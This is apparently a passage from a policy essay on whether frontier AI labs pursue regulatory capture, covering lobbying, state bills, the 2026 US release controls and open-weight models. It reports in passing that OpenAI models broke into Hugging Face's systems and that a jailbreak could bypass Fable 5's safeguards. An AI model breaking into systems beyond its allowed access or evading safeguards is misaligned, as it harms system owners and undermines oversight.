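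Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Ng repeated in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that such companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He accepted that some of the worried people were sincere.

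Ng compared regulating large models to regulating powerful electric motors. A motor of any size can go into a dangerous machine, so governments regulate the machine. He proposed stricter requirements for AI products with more users, which would fall mainly on incumbents. This approach makes sense for misinformation, where the harm grows with the audience, but works badly for hacking or biological weapons, because one attacker with one copy of a model may be enough. Ng named no company and cited no lobbying document, so his statement is an argument about incentives rather than evidence of what anyone did.

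According to Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting to capture regulation of the industry. He feared that a few American and Chinese companies would control the AI systems everyone relies on. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, Meta might profit if its open models became a standard, as Google's Android did on phones, but LeCun seemed sincere because he could have worked almost anywhere.

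LeCun made the charge again in late 2025, when he was reportedly about to leave Meta. Anthropic had just disclosed that hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation in response. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules that would disadvantage open models. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview the following spring made the general warning about AI cyberattacks look more credible than he had allowed, though they couldn't confirm Anthropic's account of that campaign.

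### Lobbying on actual bills

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe didn't match Altman's testimony. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME published in June 2023, the company argued that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. If the officials agreed, OpenAI would avoid the strictest requirements in the EU's planned AI Act.

A better test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though critics said it would make publishing the weights of a large model too risky, which should have suited a company that sells closed models. In an August letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Google, Meta and the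 start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047, and its influence on the bill's text is well documented. It asked for amendments in July 2024, and legislators adopted several of them in August. These amendments dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Because the amendments lightened the burden on every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic's competitors, it is hard to see them as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic seems to have been reducing its own costs and perhaps improving the bill.

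In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration that companies should get protection from liability if they voluntarily let a federal institute review their models (Insurance Journal, 2025). The protection would have included letting federal law override state rules on frontier security. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the institute, while a start-up would have had to negotiate one. Of all OpenAI's requests up to then, this may have come closest to giving incumbents an advantage, though it would have done so by excusing them from rules rather than imposing new ones on others.

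Altman returned to the Senate that May and stressed that American AI shouldn't be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. At his previous congressional appearance, two years earlier, he had asked for a licensing agency. Soon after the May hearing, the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Much of the industry wanted the ban, but Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

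### The accusation of October 2025

Sacks made his accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, in response to an essay by Jack Clark about being afraid of what AI was becoming. He accused the company of fear-mongering and of being mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role. California's legislature had passed SB 1047 the year before with only lukewarm support from the company. Many of the measures states considered in 2025 dealt with deepfakes and bias, which are not the dangers Anthropic usually warns about.

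A week later, Amodei published a statement pointing out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed in September, exempted smaller companies. He also said it made no sense for Anthropic to hurt start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. That is a good reason to think Anthropic doesn't want to harm start-ups that buy Claude, but a much weaker one for start-ups that run a free Chinese model, because they might be paying Anthropic if the free model weren't available.

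### The turn to binding rules

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published competing plans for federal law about a week apart. Amodei wrote that a detailed law passed in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought Mythos Preview had since made the danger from hacking undeniable, and that biological risks might soon follow. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used, and said the most powerful systems might later need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* correctly predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

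OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed turning the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national framework and strengthening CAISI, the federal testing centre. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed every provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

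OpenAI's deadline would prevent the queue that Sacks fears. But as Khan points out, it would also make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also worries that Congress could abolish the state laws immediately while CAISI might need years to develop reliable tests, leaving little state or federal regulation in the meantime.

OpenAI's blueprint promised not to lock today's industry structure into law. Khan found that promise "asserted rather than engineered", because OpenAI didn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay for the audits. A growing start-up could still face what she calls a tollbooth when it reached the frontier. However, she considers it a gap in the plan that the duty to report incidents would hardly affect open-weight developers, who can't see what people do with a downloaded model.

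Hassabis published his own proposal in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared it with Amodei's and with one Altman wrote for the Financial Times. All three chief executives wanted someone outside the company to test frontier models, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision.

| Proposal | Model for it | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | US aviation regulator (FAA) | Government can block or reverse a release |
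| OpenAI's blueprint, June | A stronger CAISI | Tester can only recommend changes |
| Hassabis, July | US brokers' self-regulator (FINRA) | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps later a condition of selling |
| Altman, Financial Times | UN nuclear agency (IAEA) | Certification linked to access to frontier models and markets |

Axios expected any complicated certification process to be "a much steeper climb" for start-ups and open-source developers than for these three companies. Hassabis's plan carries another risk, because the industry would pay for the body that judged its companies.

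On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before adjourning. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He didn't want safety policy to become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in what models could do.

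The best open model released in October was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's restricted model from June, so open models are closer to the frontier than Lehane suggested when he argued that most of them compete on cost, control and speed instead. A law that applied to every model above a certain capability would eventually cover the best open models, even if nobody intended it as a rule about open weights.

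In a sceptical report for The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. She added that OpenAI had already pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed.

Besides testing, OpenAI asked for governments to set shared standards for when and how development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that meeting those standards should take priority over making models more capable. OpenAI would also work on voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support.

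One possible standard is a limit on capability that a lab could exceed only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, but it is hard to choose a measure of capability. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks, can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. If the limit were based on perplexity, a lab could stay within it while its model became more dangerous.

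A capability limit would bind the leading companies first. They would have to stop and prove that their safeguards work while everyone behind them kept catching up, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. The limit could still suit the leaders if it let them spend less on racing each other. Antitrust authorities would probably want to examine any agreement between competitors to hold back their products. An open-weight developer that reached the limit would struggle to prove that its safeguards work, because other people can remove them.

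### Lobbying and campaign spending

American companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying, but not how much goes to each bill. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic was still expanding its Washington office in April 2026, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's new policy proposals.

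Meta spent far more on lobbying, about $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025, but much of that concerned social media and other issues largely unrelated to AI models. Nvidia, which sells AI chips and was fighting limits on exporting them, increased its spending from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025.

Early campaign money also came mostly from the side that wants lighter rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are not totals for the 2026 elections.

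These early disclosures show more money from companies and investors that would gain from lighter rules. They don't support Axios's conclusion in July that the people with the most money were lobbying hardest for regulation, though the three chief executives' essays do.

Brockman's donation to Leading the Future also complicates OpenAI's record. The first candidate the group said it would oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. Lehane now lists that act among the laws OpenAI has supported. Brockman spent his own money, not the company's, but a legislator considering a similar bill may give the donation more weight than the endorsement.

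### Intent and influence

OpenAI's behaviour looks more like opportunism than a long-term plan to shut out rivals. A company with such a plan would probably have supported SB 1047, or at least kept asking for licenses, and OpenAI did neither. It may have later supported state laws partly because it was failing to get the federal law it wanted. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported in 2026 that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing and that Lehane's state campaign was a backup. Still, OpenAI supported mandatory outside audits in Illinois, which pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who often criticises the labs.

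Anthropic has been more consistent, and has sometimes supported regulation to its own disadvantage. It opposed the ban on state laws when much of the industry and the White House wanted it, and drew Sacks's accusation a few months later. This is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but it doesn't show that the rules it now proposes would be harmless to its competitors.

There is less evidence that the labs have changed the text of rules, and little of it supports the charge that Ng, LeCun and Sacks made. The amendments to SB 1047 reduced everyone's duties. OpenAI also sought lighter rules in its paper to European officials and its request for pre-emption. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared industry weakening regulation, and these examples fit that fear better than they fit a campaign to burden small developers.

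Companies could also influence rules through public comments to federal agencies. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulation through public comments alone. Their study doesn't cover private meetings, campaign donations or state legislatures, where much of the lobbying described here took place.

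The labs may have the most influence later, when the tests are written. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, using measurements those companies supply. Some of this is unavoidable, because the companies employ most of the experts. But Khan warns that a neutral law with benchmarks written by the industry "is, in effect, an industry regime". She suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders check them and leaving the final wording to the public agency. Without these protections, a law that never mentions open weights could still come with tests that only closed models can pass.

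## What happened when the US government restricted models in 2026?

The US government began controlling the release of frontier models in June 2026, before Congress had passed any of the laws the companies were proposing. By the end of July, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model, and considered barring Chinese models that anyone can download. Until then, people arguing about whom release controls would hurt were mostly guessing.

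### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also told agencies to write tests of hacking ability, set up a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, and improve the government's defences. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. If that is right, a danger claim influenced policy in this case, as the labs' critics allege.

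Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the procedure in detail. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified method to assess a model's hacking ability and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government up to 30 days with the model before "other trusted partners" receive it. Developers and officials choose these partners together, but the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so in principle the public might never get it. The law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection, which is easier for companies that can afford a Washington law firm.

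The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security didn't think Trump had conceded much, because he cited no statute that would have allowed such a requirement and the courts would probably have blocked one.

An earlier draft of the order set the review period at 90 days. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described the cut to 30 days as the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order.

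### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers.

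An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, and the government apparently feared it would let unapproved users bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

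This kind of fear was reasonable. Outside tests had confirmed that models of this class could attack weakly defended networks, and Anthropic had justified the public release by citing safeguards that a jailbreak would defeat. But the government published no test result and no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become taking down Anthropic. Transformer, which favours government oversight of dangerous models, found it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the order.

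Access returned in stages, first for about 100 institutions and then fully on 1 July.

### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. These rules let the department tell a single company in a confidential letter that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

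Such a requirement applies only if the company is exporting something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore focuses on what happens when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But in 2016 the department explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without ever seeing the model's weights, design or code.

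Commerce could answer that a chatbot's answers are enough for distillation. Anthropic has often warned about distillation, which makes this argument awkward for the company. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the answers to ordinary software. The rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from this kind of export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the original source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

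One regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but that statute doesn't make access an export either.

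The government had few better options:

- The Biden administration had written a rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.
- Sanctions law reaches some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it, and a model's answers arguably qualify.
- The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The letter, though, restricted the models themselves and identified no such answers.

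The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. Anthropic's models were fully available again eight days later, so the order ended before anyone had settled whether it was legal.

The argument that probably protects Anthropic would give less protection to an American company about to publish a model's weights. Releasing weights is much closer to exporting technology than answering a prompt is, so a similar letter to that company would have a stronger legal basis. The company might be safe after publication, because the rules exempt software that is already widely distributed. A government that wanted to use this power against an open-weight model would therefore have to act before publication, when hardly anyone outside the company could judge whether the model was dangerous. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether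 weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a law

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and had planned to open the model to everyone. At the government's request, it instead began on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Altman announced this as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

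Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, which worried many analysts. On the day of the limited launch, *What Should Be Done* (FAI, 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the result "de facto involuntary licensing." The think tank complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. The Center for American Progress, whose politics are very different, reached the same conclusion that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's analysis, made the case again for Lawfare in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

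The label fits the events of June and July well. Developers were formally free to refuse, but Anthropic had refused to pause and lost its new product three days after launch. OpenAI, asked next, agreed to wait. Two cases are limited evidence, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but it probably also considered what had just happened to its main rival.

A proper licensing law would usually set standards that applicants could read and let them challenge decisions. Transformer called the June system "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after customers had already started using the model. Amodei had asked that month for a government power to block releases, but only for four named risks and with protections against political favouritism. The June system gave the government the power without the protections. It is hard to describe this as Anthropic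 capturing its regulator, but it does show how a power that an incumbent requests can end up with officials who dislike that incumbent.

### Who lost sales and who lost access

| Restriction | Who lost sales | Who lost access | Who got access first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, for 19 days | All customers, American and foreign | About 100 institutions, before 1 July |
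| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, for about 12 days | Customers outside the preview | Trusted partners known to the government |

Both incumbents lost revenue from their newest models but could keep selling older ones. Anthropic probably lost some business to OpenAI and Google while Fable 5 was unavailable. The effect on customers who weren't on a list is a more lasting question.

Two hypothetical companies search their clients' software for security flaws. One is a large contractor with access to the GPT-5.6 preview, and the other has eight employees and no access. For 12 days, the contractor can offer a better search than the small firm, which can't buy access at any price. A 12-day gap won't usually ruin a business, but the June order sets no maximum for early access. The next gap could last six months, and by then the small firm's clients might have left. An exemption for small developers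 wouldn't help the firm, because it never trained a model and doesn't have to file safety reports.

Foreign users were worse off. FAI described those with access to GPT-5.6 as a small set of US companies. In June, Commerce had excluded people who were neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations incorporated outside the country. A Toronto bank that wanted to check its own software had no obvious way to qualify. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

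If anything, open-weight developers gained, because a company that had just lost Fable 5 without warning had a new reason to prefer a model it could keep on its own machines. The first American release controls on frontier models hurt two closed incumbents and small firms that were their customers, while making open competitors more attractive. The effect on developers was roughly the opposite of what critics of the labs had predicted.

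Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the change in mid-July as a transfer of power from technology companies to the government. That seems right, but before June, Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos Preview by itself, and a small firm outside that group was just as excluded. The government took over the list without making it any easier for outsiders to find out how to get on it.

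### A rulebook that nobody could photograph

The June order gave officials until 1 August to turn the voluntary review into a working procedure. They met the deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August they briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They decided not to publish the procedure.

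Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers a model if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment, the company keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have only limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, and they asked for models that were nearly ready for release.

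Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the limit on employees is stricter than most earlier proposals. Companies often use a new model internally for months before they sell it. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, so models can evidently be dangerous before launch. Yet according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the framework has no process for telling the public about such incidents before release.

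According to the same September report, companies influenced the text by sending back edits to a draft that officials had shared. The White House then presented the final version at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, and the companies have been working largely from memory since. Semafor had reported before the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't yet seen the details. Both accounts can be true if the companies had seen only the draft.

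None of this matters much to a university group with a modest model, because the framework probably doesn't cover it. The secrecy is a bigger problem for a company catching up with the leaders. Without a definition of "state-of-the-art", the company can't tell whether officials expect to see its next model. If it wasn't at the briefing, it may not know enough to decide whether to volunteer, a concern people in the industry raised with Semafor. Its larger competitors have edited a draft and know which officials to call.

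This would be an obvious place to look for regulatory capture, but outsiders cannot apply Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires knowing what the companies changed and whether the change made the rule worse for the public. The companies' edits might have weakened the review, burdened rivals, or corrected technical mistakes. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for it. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped American companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

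### The proposal to bar Chinese models

While officials were writing the framework for closed models, the companies that make those models faced a more immediate business threat from China. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and its low price and strong general performance alarmed Silicon Valley. Within days, some US officials reportedly wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

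Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes several tools available to officials. In 2025 the administration had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. The Commerce Department had also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a license to deal with. A milder idea was an official advisory against using the models. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against foreign companies that were "stealing from our great companies" through distillation.

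None of these tools could shut off Kimi K3 as the June letter shut off Fable 5. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. Moonshot is outside American jurisdiction, and K3's weights were public from 27 July. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

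A ban would therefore have fallen on the American companies that use or host the models, many of them start-ups, because those were the users the US government could reach. A start-up that had adapted Kimi K2.5 would have had to rebuild its product on a weaker American open model or pay for a closed one. Criminals who had already downloaded the model could have kept using it. On the available evidence, this proposal would have hurt small developers more than any other made in 2026 and done the least to reduce misuse.

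There is a better security argument for limiting Chinese models in particular settings. A defence contractor or a power company has good reason to worry about hidden flaws in a model from a rival state. But that would justify a rule on government purchasing or critical infrastructure, which needn't cover a start-up making a homework app.

### The letter and the company that didn't sign

The industry responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Masnick credits Nvidia with organising it, while Willison credits Microsoft. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon, Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation.

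The signatories argued that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because these too "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few closed models run everything, each becomes a single point of failure. Fable 5 was a recent example, although that failure was political. The signatories also defended distillation as a common technique for improving and testing models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft. Willison found only this passage surprising.

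Most of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia is one of the main American developers of open models and sells the chips that run them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers where customers can run downloaded models. The OpenAI and Google signatures are harder to explain by self-interest, since a ban would have removed a cheap competitor to the models they sell. That gives their signatures a little extra weight, but both companies signed only after their absence had drawn public attention, when refusing could have hurt their reputations.

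Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, still refused. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights strengthen some kinds of competition. But he didn't accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He wanted tests before release to settle that question and the one about attackers and defenders.

He also thought the dispute missed the main danger. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, he wrote that his primary fear was an authoritarian government, most likely China's, building stronger models than America's and using them for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the public can download the model. The worst case might be a model that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. Restricting which models American businesses may run would do nothing to prevent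 this. He proposed three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

### Would the alternatives still hobble open models?

In his Techdirt headline, Masnick writes that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He argues that people should treat open models as infrastructure. Linux became the basis of the open internet, and an open-weight model could do the same for the next generation of software. If Washington holds these models back, he argues, developers elsewhere will build on them anyway, and the result will be less American. He also has little sympathy for complaints about distillation from companies that trained their own models on whatever text they could find. Anthropic, for example, paid a large settlement over a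 library of pirated books.

His charge is partly right, but the three measures would affect open developers in different ways.

Chip controls apply to exports to China, so they wouldn't impose obligations on American open-weight developers. They would still affect American start-ups, which get many of their best free models from Chinese labs. Amodei says the purpose is to keep those labs from building models as powerful as America's. If the controls work, the next Kimi model will be weaker or arrive later. American developers could fill the gap, and Nvidia would like to, but start-ups choosing a model this year are limited to those already available.

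The effect of a distillation law depends almost entirely on how Congress defines the offence. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation operation against it so far. A company that extracts answers from a competitor on that scale, in breach of its terms, doesn't need protection, but a graduate student who trains a small model on 5,000 answers from Claude is also distilling. If the law simply added heavier penalties for breaching a company's terms of service, Anthropic and its peers could decide who was allowed to learn from their models. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to build competing products. A law limited to large, deceptive operations would be far less dangerous to small developers. Amodei's phrase "industrial-scale" suggests he meant the narrower version, but he didn't propose a threshold.

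Distillation may also be harder to prove than Bessent implied. Masnick's contacts doubted that Moonshot had enough time to copy Fable 5. The model was publicly available for about 18 days before Kimi K3's launch, three in June and the rest from 1 July. That is very little time to build a model, though Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, or used answers from earlier Claude models.

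Mandatory testing would formally apply the same rules to open and closed models, and Amodei noted that recent proposals would exempt the less capable models of start-ups and universities. But an open model would be less likely to pass, because anyone can remove its refusals and a competent tester would take that into account. It might fail even if a closed model with the same hacking ability passed. This puts open developers at a disadvantage, but one that reflects a real difference in risk. Masnick's headline is too strong for this measure, which would let most open models through, but it is more accurate for the other two.

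### Open models stayed outside the framework

Despite the alarm in July, the August framework left out open-weight models. Axios reported this from several people briefed on the 4 August meetings, and added that the text includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models after their release. Nolan's source also said open-weight models appeared to have been left out. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), a report for the Daily Signal, confirmed the exemption, but her sources said officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models later. The document is secret, so these reports rely on anonymous accounts, though the accounts agree on the main point.

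Mitchell also reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump the week before. The timing invites suspicion, but a simpler explanation is that the framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. As the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer told Axios, the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

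Nolan found open developers divided over whether the exemption helped them. They avoid the delay and paperwork of a review, which helps anyone trying to catch up. But some feared that cautious customers would prefer closed models that the government had examined. A bank's compliance department, for example, might well require a US government review regardless of what the framework says. Companies working with open weights also weren't sure whether they could volunteer for one.

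The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because open models most need a review before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, expected the arrangement to give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the White House probably didn't want. Both comments imply that the exemption put incumbents at a disadvantage, since a closed American model faces a government review that a Chinese open model with similar abilities avoids.

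### The accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed another voluntary agreement. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Amodei, standing with the other executives, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

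The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire the outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the break-in at Hugging Face.

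Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and set no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. None of the December commitments covers publishing weights, even though Nvidia and Meta have both published open models, and none applies to companies outside the six.

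For now, the accord places no direct burden on small developers. That could change, because the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. All six signatories have boards, security departments and enough revenue that an audit is a minor expense. A non-profit with four engineers may have no independent directors to put on a committee, so a law copied from the accord without an exemption would require it to build a corporate structure before it could publish a model.

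## What would current laws and bills require of small and open developers?

The laws passed so far require almost nothing of a university group or a start-up that adapts someone else's model. They put more pressure on a company that has little revenue but trains a model near the frontier and publishes its weights. That company might be able to raise the money that some of its duties would require. Other duties would depend on its being able to monitor its users, recall the model or switch it off, which is impossible at any budget once other people have copies.

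The bills now before Congress are much stricter than the laws, and most would let the government block a release.

### Measuring a model by its training

Nearly all of these rules start from the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

When the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

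Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25. Meta published models of both sizes in 2024. The EU's main threshold, 10^25, falls between them, while California's, 10^26, is above both, so the larger model counts as potentially dangerous in the EU but not in California.

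An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. These figures cover only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments.

The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small share of the total. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the figure for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. A FLOP threshold is therefore a better measure of what a developer spent on training than of what the model can do.

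### Europe's exemption for open models

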